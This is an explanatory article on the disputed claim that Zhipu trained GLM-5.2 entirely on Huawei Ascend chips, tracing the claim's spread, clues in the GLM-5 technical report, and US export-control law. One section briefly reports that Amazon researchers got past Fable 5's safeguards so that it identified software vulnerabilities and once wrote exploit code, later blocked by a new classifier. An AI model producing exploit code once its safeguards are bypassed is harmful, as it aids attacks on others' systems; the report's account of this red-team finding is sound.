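# GLM-5.2, Huawei's Ascend chips and US export controls on Zhipu

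## What was reported about GLM-5.2 in June 2026?

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Zhipu released in June 2026. Within weeks, Tom's Hardware, the Russian site 3dnews and other outlets reported that Zhipu had trained it entirely on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, with no hardware from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Zhipu is on a US trade blacklist, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so many readers concluded that the restrictions had failed. The training claim is disputed because research reported in December 2026 suggests that Zhipu used Nvidia hardware instead.

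### Zhipu and its model

The computer scientists Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in 2019 as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The company uses the name Z.ai abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive items under US export rules. A year later Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology.

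On Saturday 13 June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan, a paid service for programmers, and promised a free public release later that week. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that Zhipu's shares had risen by as much as 48% by Monday morning. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis dates the public repository to 16 June, and Zhipu announced the open release on 17 June.

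Zhipu gave away the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the MIT licence that Zhipu chose also allows people to alter the model and sell services built on it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a review on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. The weights also don't reliably show which make of chip was used to train the model.

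GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active at a time, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Nvidia puts the total at 753 billion. The model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which part of the network consists of many parallel blocks, or "experts". For each token (a word or fragment of a word), a small routing component picks the few experts that will process it. Using only about a twentieth of the parameters per token reduces the computation needed, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. At two bytes per parameter, the full-precision version takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer can hold in memory.

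GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens at once (its "context window"), compared with 200,000 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Long contexts take a lot of computation because the model must search for the earlier tokens relevant to each new one. According to Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, groups of four layers now share one search, which cuts the floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of computation) per token by a factor of 2.9 at full context.

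GLM-5.2 is no longer Zhipu's newest model. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and on 23 November *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that GLM-5.4 had arrived.

### Training, inference and the chips that do them

Companies build and run such models on AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend family, which includes the 910B and the later 910C, is a Chinese alternative. An accelerator's usefulness depends on its memory and software as well as its arithmetic speed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, supplies it with data, and the processor sits idle if the data arrives too slowly. The software stack is the layers of programs between a model's code and the chip. Nvidia's stack is CUDA, while Huawei's includes CANN and MindSpore, a framework for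 building and training models. A developer who moves from one company's chips to the other's has to adapt and retune a lot of code.

Training and inference use this equipment differently. In training, the model repeatedly predicts text from an enormous body of data, and software adjusts the weights after each round to reduce the error. Thousands of accelerators share the work and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, and a much smaller group of accelerators can serve a request without waiting for the others in the data centre.

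Training has two main phases. Pre-training, usually the larger, teaches the model to predict the text in a vast collection. Zhipu's repository lists 28.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data for GLM-5, the February 2026 model that began the series. Post-training then shapes the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved only the post-training.

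The phrase "trained on Huawei chips" is ambiguous because a company can use different chips for pre-training, post-training and serving customers. The model card from NVIDIA (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a development of GLM-5.1, and all three models from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 are the same size. Much of the computation behind GLM-5.2 probably took place months before its release, in the pre-training of GLM-5. The claim that GLM-5.2 was trained "entirely on Ascend" covers every stage of training, so evidence about one stage is not enough to establish it.

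### The press reports

On 30 June, Tom's Hardware published *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5*, by the freelance writer Luke James. James first wrote that GLM-5.2 was "purportedly trained entirely on Huawei Ascend chips". Further down, he wrote that Zhipu "says" it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910B processors, using MindSpore and no Nvidia silicon at any stage, but he named no document or spokesperson for this. In the next sentence, he argued that the US chip controls existed to prevent this kind of result and had "evidently failed". He had by then dropped the word "purportedly", and he went on to write that GLM-5.2 "demonstrates" what a fully domestic stack can produce.

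He did not conclude that Huawei had caught up with Nvidia. He cited an estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, and summed up his reservation as "model parity =/= hardware parity". The reservation is sound, because a developer with weaker chips can use more of them, run them for longer, or improve its data and methods. Two models with equal scores may therefore have come from very unequal hardware.

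James also repeated Huawei's claim that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had handled the post-training of V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If true, he wrote, this shows that Chinese chips can run "training-class jobs". But it is weak support for the story about Zhipu, because the cluster was a hundredth the size of the one Zhipu supposedly used, and post-training V4 doesn't show that Ascend chips could have pre-trained a model on 28.5 trillion tokens.

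Other outlets hedged less, or hedged different claims. The Next Web (2026) stated as fact on 2 July that GLM-5.2 was trained and runs on Chinese chips. It kept "reportedly" for the cluster of 100,000 chips, added AMD and Intel to the list of absent suppliers, and called the result a direct answer to Washington's restrictions. The Korean outlet Digital Today, drawing on the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt, wrote that Zhipu itself had said it used only Ascend accelerators. The details predated GLM-5.2. In February, Intelligibberish's blog post *GLM-5* (2026) had given the same 100,000 chips and the same framework for GLM-5.

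Zhipu's launch announcement gave Chinese chips a narrower role, in inference. A report of 17 June on the financial portal East Money, 东方财富网's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2，适配华为昇腾、摩尔线程、沐曦等国产算力平台* (2026), lists Ascend alongside the chips of seven other Chinese makers, including Moore Threads and Cambricon, and says Zhipu had adapted the model to run on all of them from the first day. Inclusion in this list is not evidence that Ascend, or any of the other chips, was used to train GLM-5.2. Similarly, Nvidia has offered GLM-5.2 through its own online service since 2 July, but that does not show that the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

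### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The story was striking partly because of a coincidence in timing. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic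 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day.

The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic complied but objected that the finding was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

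GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 for web front-ends on Code Arena, a leaderboard where people compare models' programming work without knowing which model produced it. Once Fable 5 was gone, Zhipu could claim first place among the models still available. GLM-5.2's lower price added to its appeal, at $4.40 per million output tokens against $50 for Fable 5. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 was still on sale, however, and had beaten GLM-5.2 on two of the tests James cited. James therefore overstated the case in writing that the most capable model many people outside the United States could legally use was now a free download from a blacklisted Chinese company.

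Investors and commentators were still enthusiastic. On 22 June Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion, about US$128 billion. Four days later Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, compared GLM-5.2's reception to that of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had driven down American technology shares in January 2025. Fortune (2026) later quoted Angelopoulos of Arena, which runs the leaderboard, as saying that restrictions on an American model could immediately create an opening for a Chinese one.

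On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on the evening of 30 June, hours after James's article appeared, it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interval since the shutdown at 18 days.

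The June order and the chip restrictions are both called "export controls", which made them easy to confuse. The order kept foreigners from using an American model, while the chip restrictions limit the hardware that Chinese companies can obtain. Only the chip restrictions are relevant to how Zhipu trained GLM-5.2, which was ready for customers a day after the order arrived.

### Two questions in one story

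Documents or testimony from people who worked on the clusters could settle which chips trained GLM-5.2, but they would not settle whether the export controls have failed, which is a judgement. Even if Zhipu used 100,000 Ascend chips, the controls might still have made it spend time and money that a competitor with free access to Nvidia's products would have saved. If it used Nvidia chips, GLM-5.2 is no proof of Chinese self-sufficiency, but that alone would not show that the controls worked, and much would depend on how and when Zhipu got access to the chips.

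Whether the controls "failed" also depends on what they were expected to do. James judged them by whether they kept a model of this quality out of China's reach. If they were expected only to slow Chinese developers down, the question is how much sooner or more cheaply Zhipu could have built GLM-5.2 without them.

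## Has Zhipu said that it trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips?

Zhipu has apparently not said that it trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Digital Today and Luke James of Tom's Hardware both attributed the claim to Zhipu without citing a document or a spokesperson, and no first-hand statement has been found since. Zhipu presents Huawei's Ascend chips as hardware for running its models in both its launch material and its technical report. The claim about training appeared on third-party websites in February 2026, around the release of GLM-5, and writers applied it to GLM-5.2 four months later.

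### How "inference" became "training"

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February. The same day Reuters, citing a company press release, reported that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". It named Huawei's Ascend chips and chips from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin.

The sentence is awkward, since running a finished model is not a way to develop one. It probably means that Zhipu had prepared the model to run on these chips once it was finished. Developers often adapt a finished model to several makes of chip, but splitting a training run across four makers' incompatible hardware would have been extremely difficult. Other outlets understood the announcement this way. Caixin Global (2026) reported the next day that GLM-5 supported domestic chips, and The Decoder reported that it ran on Nvidia's GPUs as well as on Chinese ones. A reader could still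 conclude that "for inference" was a slip and that Zhipu must have trained the model on these chips, especially since the story goes on to mention Beijing's wish that Chinese companies use domestic chips for both training and inference. But that part of the story is about government policy.

The Reuters sentence could also be literally true if Zhipu used Chinese chips for the inference in reinforcement learning and other chips for the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning involves inference because the model has to generate a huge number of attempts at its tasks. Nothing in Zhipu's technical report supports this possibility, and a detail about number formats, discussed below, makes it unlikely for the Ascend 910B.

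By 12 February an unofficial website about GLM-5 was claiming that Zhipu had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework. It gave no source, and it got other facts wrong. It said the model had 745 billion parameters, 44 billion of them active, but the correct figures are 744 billion and 40 billion. It also described the MIT licence as "expected" and the open weights as due later in the quarter, although Zhipu had released the weights under that licence the day before. At least some of the text was therefore probably written before the launch, when its writer could only guess. The same wrong parameter counts appear in wildcatqz's *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*, a summary on Feedbagel.

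If the training claim is as old as the rest of that text, it did not begin as a misreading of Reuters. Either way, the MindSpore detail can't have come from the Reuters story, which does not mention MindSpore. Zhipu did announce in January that it had trained GLM-Image, a smaller image model, on Ascend chips. Someone may have assumed the same of the flagship model, but this is a guess about the claim's origin.

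Within days, on 16 February, the news site Machine Herald published *Zhipu AI's GLM-5 Becomes the First Frontier Model Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips* (2026), an article generated by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The article's opening attributes the claim to "the company", but it later cites two websites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, for the details. It ends by acknowledging that the claim lacks independent verification.

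The current version of Digital Applied's article *GLM-5 Released* (2026) doesn't support the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips. It describes the training hardware as unconfirmed, points out that Reuters wrote "for inference", and notes that Zhipu made no claim for GLM-5 like the one it made for GLM-Image. Either Machine Herald misread the article or Digital Applied corrected it afterwards. A correction seems more likely, because a passage near the end still calls GLM-5 proof that frontier training doesn't require Nvidia hardware, which conflicts with describing the training hardware as unconfirmed.

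A post on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, gave the claim more authority. *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026) says Reuters reported that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend, used MindSpore and did not depend on Nvidia. The Reuters story of 11 February contains none of this. A surviving copy of an earlier version of the post immediately follows these claims by calling the achievement a geopolitical statement. The current version adds that Zhipu has not confirmed the report, but it still misattributes the claims to Reuters and still ends by describing a model built "on domestic Chinese hardware".

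### The 100,000 chips

The early versions of the claim, on the unofficial website and in Machine Herald, did not give the size of the cluster. The earliest known mention of "100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips" is in a post that Intelligibberish published on 22 February, eleven days after the launch, which stated the figure as fact.

Other sites then repeated the figure. AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* opens with it and calls the model the clearest signal yet that US export controls had not stopped China from building frontier AI. Readers of such sites had therefore seen this conclusion months before the excitement over GLM-5.2. By the end of March, awesome-ai-radar, a digest of AI news on GitHub, had also repeated the figure, and its author hedged only the statement that GLM-5 was the first model of its kind. None of these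 writers tied the figure to a purchase, a data centre or a document from Zhipu. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they could all have copied the figure from the same source.

A later report makes it less likely that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on a cluster of 100,000 chips, but doesn't rule it out. On 20 July Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Zhipu had finished a one-gigawatt data centre filled only with Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. According to James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), the same person told Bloomberg that Zhipu had by then built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. "More than 10,000" could include 100,000, but if Zhipu had used a cluster that large months earlier, it would be strange to describe its capacity by a threshold a tenth of that size, though the source may have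 been speaking loosely.

The new data centre is not evidence of how Zhipu trained GLM-5.2, which came out more than a month before the report. Bloomberg's source described the site as a place for training future GLM models and did not name the maker of its chips. James suggested it was Huawei, writing that Zhipu's "recent training history points to Huawei". His evidence was the unconfirmed claim that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, to which he had by now restored the word "purportedly".

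### The claim reaches GLM-5.2

On 18 June Decrypt repeated the claim, this time about GLM-5.2, without giving a source. Jinju Hong then attributed the claim to Zhipu when she retold Decrypt's article in Digital Today, but she did not quote the company on this point.

James's article followed on 30 June and gave the same hardware details as the Intelligibberish post. If Zhipu had briefed him separately, the article would probably have included something new, such as a location, a training time or an executive's name. The simplest explanation is that he took the details from the February posts, directly or through an intermediary, and believed that they came from the company.

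### What Zhipu announced

In its launch announcement of 17 June, Zhipu mentioned Chinese chips only as hardware for running GLM-5.2. The China Securities Journal, in a report republished by East Money, describes the work with these chips as "inference adaptation" and adds that Zhipu's own online service for the model relied on several Chinese platforms. The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, also reported adaptation only for online inference. Neither report mentions the chips used in training.

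The Chinese wording may have added to the confusion. *Suanli*, the word for "computing power" in the announcement, covers both training and inference, so readers can infer more from a headline about a model on "domestic *suanli*" than the text below it supports. The China Securities Journal added that Huawei's Ascend 950 supernode, a large group of chips linked to work as one machine, should become a strong computing base for GLM-5.2 after the supernode's release in the second half of the year. That was a forecast about serving the model, since Zhipu could not have trained an already released model on a product that was not yet on the market.

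If Zhipu had trained its flagship model on Ascend, without any American chips, it would probably have said so. Reuters had noted in February that Beijing was keen to show progress towards self-sufficiency in chips, and Zhipu had publicised the Ascend training of GLM-Image only a month before. The company was also willing to touch on politics in June. The Paper pointed out that Anthropic had received the US order on Fable 5 at 5.21 pm on 12 June, and that Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers at 5.21 pm Beijing time the next day, perhaps as a reply. Zhipu also advertised the model's licence as having no regional limits.

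Zhipu's silence doesn't amount to a denial that it trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Because it is on the Entity List, Zhipu might not want to reveal its suppliers, whether they are Huawei or a company renting out Nvidia chips. It may also have trained the model on a mixture of hardware, which would have been harder to advertise. Either possibility would explain the silence better than Zhipu having trained the model entirely on Huawei chips and forgotten to say so.

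The pages that accompany the models mention Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips, but none as the hardware used to train GLM-5.2. In the model card for GLM-5, Ascend appears in a link to a deployment guide, beside commands for starting the model on a server. A copy of the GLM-5.2 card on a Hugging Face site for Dell's customers, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists Dell machines with Nvidia's H200 and two AMD chips as compatible. Zhipu's launch post for GLM-5.2 mentions Nvidia's H100 only because a benchmark called PostTrainBench gives each AI agent one and measures how much the agent can improve a small model.

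### Chinese chips in the GLM-5 technical report

*GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), a technical report that researchers at Zhipu and Tsinghua University published on 17 February under the name GLM-5 Team, is the most detailed first-hand source. Zhipu does not appear to have written a separate report for the later models. SemiAnalysis notes that the GLM-5.1 model card cites the GLM-5 report, and Zhipu's repository still refers readers of the GLM-5.2 page to it.

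In the introduction, the team describes GLM-5 as "full-stack adapted to Chinese GPU ecosystems" and lists seven makers, starting with Huawei. According to the next sentence, the adaptation ranges from the low-level programs that run on the chip up to "inference frameworks", though "full-stack" alone might suggest that it included training. Section 5 of the report uses Huawei's Atlas machines, which contain Ascend chips, as its worked example.

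The first step there is quantisation, storing the model's weights with fewer bits. The team wanted to fit the model, which takes up 1.5 terabytes at full precision, into a single Atlas 800T A3 machine. It reduced the experts, which hold most of the weights, to 4-bit integers, and the attention layers and other standard blocks to 8-bit integers. This saves memory when the model is running, but developers can't train a model on such coarse numbers alone. Each training step changes a weight very slightly, and a 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, so most of the changes would be lost to rounding.

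The report does mention 4-bit numbers in training, at the stage where the model learns from worked examples. There the team used "quantisation-aware" training, in which the software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights and imitates the rounding so that the model learns to tolerate it. This prepares the model to run at lower cost later, but it does not show which chips the team trained it on.

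The second step was to write fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and fusing several into one avoids moving intermediate results in and out of memory. One of the fused kernels combines 13 small operations that come before attention. Another selects the most relevant earlier tokens from a cache and computes attention over them in parallel. When a model generates an answer, such a cache holds results from text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. In training, the software already has the whole text and can process its tokens together.

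Third, the team adapted two inference engines, SGLang and a version of vLLM for Ascend. These programs receive users' requests and divide them among the chips. The section ends by claiming that one Chinese machine matched "dual-GPU international clusters" and halved the cost of deployment for long texts. The comparison is vague, but it is plainly about the cost of serving the model.

A section on training with Ascend would have had different contents. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend, covers the organisation of the cluster, communication between chips, memory for the optimiser (the part of the software that updates the weights) and recovery from faults. The GLM-5 report discusses several of these subjects, but in its general sections on training, where the team does not connect them with Huawei.

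### Clues in the sections on training

Those sections do not identify the chips that Zhipu trained on, give a cluster size, or mention MindSpore. That leaves a few indirect clues.

The weakest clue is vocabulary. The team writes of "GPU memory", "GPU utilization" and "GPU idle time", and many readers take "GPU" to mean an Nvidia product. But the team's introduction also puts Ascend under "Chinese GPU ecosystems". Where the team describes Ascend in detail, it uses Huawei's own term, "NPU" (neural processing unit). One might expect "NPU" in the training sections too if the training had taken place on Ascend, but the report has many authors, so their choice of words is not strong evidence.

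The section on pre-training mentions one Nvidia chip by name, the H800, which was made for the Chinese market. The team says that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in its V3 model to suit the H800, and that this choice was wrong for other hardware. Attention heads are parallel units that each capture different relations between tokens. Zhipu used a third fewer of them and made each one larger. Its stated purpose was to reduce the computation needed for decoding, which is the generation of text, while keeping the training computation the same. The passage suggests that Zhipu had a variety of chips in mind for serving the model when it designed GLM-5, which agrees with its announcements. It doesn't show whether Zhipu trained the model on the H800 or on other hardware.

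The number format used in reinforcement learning is more informative. In this phase, one set of chips runs the current model to produce attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and another set updates the weights based on the attempts' scores. Zhipu generated the rollouts in FP8, a format that stores a floating-point number in eight bits. Nvidia has supported FP8 arithmetic since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Huawei's 910 generation doesn't support it natively and calculates with 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers. Huawei introduced FP8 with the Ascend 950. When the team did put GLM-5 on Ascend, it used integers throughout, which is consistent with the 910 generation's lack of native FP8 support.

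So the FP8 rollouts are evidence against the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on the 910B alone, but they don't quite refute it. Software can store weights in FP8 and convert them to 16 bits just before each calculation, which reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Zhipu could also have produced the rollouts on another Chinese company's chips, in which case "entirely on Ascend" would be false but "no Nvidia" might still be true. The rollouts also don't show which chips Zhipu used for pre-training, which may have taken place on a different cluster.

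The strongest clue comes from a problem the team met in the same phase. GLM-5's indexer scores the earlier tokens in a text and uses an operation called top-k to keep the 2,048 most relevant for the attention calculation. Some fast versions of top-k are non-deterministic, meaning they may pick slightly different tokens when given the same input twice. This harms reinforcement learning, because the chips that update the weights may use a different selection from the chips that generated the attempt.

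The team compared several versions of the top-k operation, including one in SGLang written for Nvidia's CUDA and another type written in TileLang, a language for writing kernels. The team reports that with such non-deterministic versions, performance collapsed after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. It used torch.topk, a slower but deterministic function from the widely used framework PyTorch, for all the reinforcement learning.

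The team describes what happened when it used SGLang's CUDA code in training, so it must have had hardware that could run it. A mention alone wouldn't show this, because SGLang is public software. CUDA code runs directly on Nvidia GPUs, but someone would have had to rewrite it for Ascend. Some other Chinese chipmakers offer tools for translating CUDA programs, so Zhipu could have used their chips instead. Zhipu probably ran at least some of its reinforcement learning experiments on Nvidia hardware. The passage doesn't show how many it ran there, or whether the final version of GLM-5 was trained on the same machines.

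The choice of torch.topk as the default is evidence against the MindSpore part of the story, at least for reinforcement learning. PyTorch and MindSpore are rival frameworks, and a team that trained everything in MindSpore would have had no obvious reason to default to a PyTorch function. The choice is not evidence against the use of Ascend, because PyTorch can also run on Huawei's chips through an adapter. *SLAI T-Rex* used a version of the PyTorch-based program TorchTitan for Ascend, along with MindSpeed, a Huawei library separate from MindSpore.

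Much the same holds for slime, the framework that Zhipu used for reinforcement learning. Machine Herald lists its main parts as SGLang and Megatron-LM, a training library developed at Nvidia. In the same article, it says that Zhipu trained GLM-5 with MindSpore, but does not remark on the mismatch. Megatron-LM normally runs on Nvidia's chips, but MindSpeed is partly meant to make it work on Ascend. The layout of the machines is also ambiguous. The team gives an example in which it spread the model over 64 accelerators in eight machines, and eight per machine is usual both in Nvidia's servers and in Huawei's servers for the 910B.

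The clues make it unlikely that GLM-5 was trained only on Ascend chips, and even less likely that it was trained only with MindSpore. But almost all of them concern reinforcement learning. The report has almost no information about pre-training, which probably took most of the computation.

### Why the hardware behind GLM-5 matters for GLM-5.2

All this evidence concerns GLM-5, and it applies to GLM-5.2 only as far as the newer model builds on the older one. Zhipu has not published a full account of how it made GLM-5.2, but the shared technical report and the gap of only four months between the models are further signs that it continued training GLM-5's weights instead of starting again.

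Continuing to train an existing model takes far less compute. For example, Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with ordinary attention and switched to sparse attention, with the indexer, near the end. The switch began with 1,000 warm-up steps, each on 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens, or about 2.8 billion tokens in all. Another 20 billion tokens of training followed, bringing the total to roughly 23 billion, less than 0.1% of the tokens used to train the base model. Extending the context window from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens took another 50 billion.

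GLM-5.2's shared indexer search and longer context window were changes of the same type. Zhipu writes in its launch post that it "substantially expanded" training on million-token contexts for programming tasks, such as large software projects and complex debugging, but it gives no amount. Each token also takes more computation in a very long text than in a short one. Even so, this training stage could have been many times larger than GLM-5's and still been small compared with the original pre-training.

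If Zhipu pre-trained GLM-5 on Nvidia chips, the claim that it trained GLM-5.2 "entirely on Ascend" is false. The claim would also be false if Zhipu used Nvidia chips for a later stage of training, and the CUDA experiments suggest that it may have.

Zhipu may still have moved some of the later training to Ascend between February and June. *SLAI T-Rex* shows that Huawei's chips can handle this type of work on a large mixture-of-experts model, and Zhipu had reason to try because it was short of computing power. When it raised the price of its coding plan in February, it said it had been "pushing every chip to its limit" even before GLM-5 came out, but it didn't name the make of chip.

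There are also signs that Zhipu has been working on training with Chinese chips since then. On 9 November, the financial commentator Guo Shiliang published *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军* (2026), whose headline refers to Zhipu's "domestic-card training pipeline" and the 150 people who built it behind closed doors. The article appeared on East Money's platform for self-published commentary, three days after Zhipu announced a partnership with the state-owned operator China Mobile. It is a lead to follow up rather than a company statement, and a pipeline reported in November may be newer than GLM-5.2.

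## What do US export controls forbid Zhipu to do?

US export controls mostly restrict what other companies may supply to Zhipu, and they stop it from buying advanced Nvidia chips. Until November 2026, Zhipu could still generally rent those chips from a data centre abroad. Buying Huawei's Ascend chips was riskier under US law than renting Nvidia chips abroad, because the US government presumes that Huawei had the Ascend chips made in violation of US export rules.

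### Zhipu's entry on the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Entity List is a supplement to these regulations. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, decides by majority vote whom to add to the list. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

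On 16 January 2025, the committee added the main Zhipu company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related companies in Beijing, Shanghai and three other cities (Federal Register, 2025). The entry lists "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as an alias, so it covered the name under which Zhipu later sold shares in Hong Kong.

In a one-sentence explanation, the committee found that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It described no military project or customer. In a statement that Geopolitechs (2025) published in Chinese and English, Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had the core technology of large models from end to end. The claim about technology may be true of Zhipu's methods, but the company does not make the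 chips it trains on.

Since then, anyone supplying Zhipu with an item subject to the EAR has needed a licence. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them by default. The requirement covers all such items, including chips too weak for any other rule to restrict. It applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A Beijing distributor therefore needs a licence to sell Zhipu an American server that is already in China.

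### What the listing leaves legal

The licence requirement covers goods, software and technology sent to Zhipu. Nvidia may not sell Zhipu a chip without a licence, and an American company could also need one to sell software to Zhipu or share unpublished chip designs with it. The requirement doesn't stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.2, running it or paying Zhipu for its online service, and Nvidia can offer the model to its own customers. It also doesn't freeze Zhipu's money, as financial sanctions would.

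Zhipu also remains free to publish its weights. BIS created a control on model weights in January 2025, as part of a global licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

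The listing's requirement applies to new exports and transfers, so Zhipu could keep American chips it already owned lawfully.

### The chip rules for all of China

Zhipu could not have bought H100s freely even if BIS had never listed it. BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in China since October 2022, and the H100 was above the limits from the start. In *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the law firm Morrison Foerster says the purpose is to restrict China's access to technology that would support military modernisation. BIS gave a similar reason for listing Zhipu.

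The first version of the controls covered a chip only if both its arithmetic and its connections to other chips were fast, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result in China as the H800. Any Chinese company could legally buy H800s until late 2023, including Zhipu, which was not yet on the Entity List. BIS then closed the gap, a year after the first version, with a new package of rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) notes that the package kept the licence requirement for the whole of China.

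BIS now measures chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some chips below that threshold also need one.

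A supplier also needs a licence to provide such chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, so Zhipu can't avoid the restrictions by buying H100s for its own data centre in Singapore.

### Why Huawei's chips fall under American law

Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and Huawei designs its chips in China. The United States claims authority over both companies' chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain American software or technology, or if it was made with factory equipment that is itself such a direct product. Most designers of advanced chips use American software, and most factories use some American machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

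The rule has several versions, and BIS added more in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One version covers advanced computing chips as a class. Another applies when certain companies on the Entity List take part in a transaction. These include Huawei, which was listed in 2019 according to BusinessWorld, and a footnote to its entry extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made products. Zhipu's entry has no such footnote, but this makes little difference for advanced chips because the advanced computing version already covers them.

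BIS applied this reasoning to Ascend on 13 May 2025 in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. BIS presumes that the prohibition covers the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips.

According to the guidance, either Huawei probably used American software to design the chips, or the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology. In that case the chips are subject to the EAR. Huawei then probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed another to deliver the finished chips. Unless BIS granted these licences, someone probably broke the rules before any customer used the chips, and anyone who has read the guidance would struggle to claim they didn't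 know about that likely violation.

BIS's guidance says that using the chips "risks violating" export controls, whereas the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* says that it violates them. A user could in principle rebut the presumption by showing that the supplier had the necessary licences. The original Ascend 910 isn't on BIS's list, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei bought it legally from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2019 and 2020. The law firm Hughes Hubbard concluded in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* that data centres that want to comply would have to stop using the chips until the supplier confirmed a licence or they obtained one themselves.

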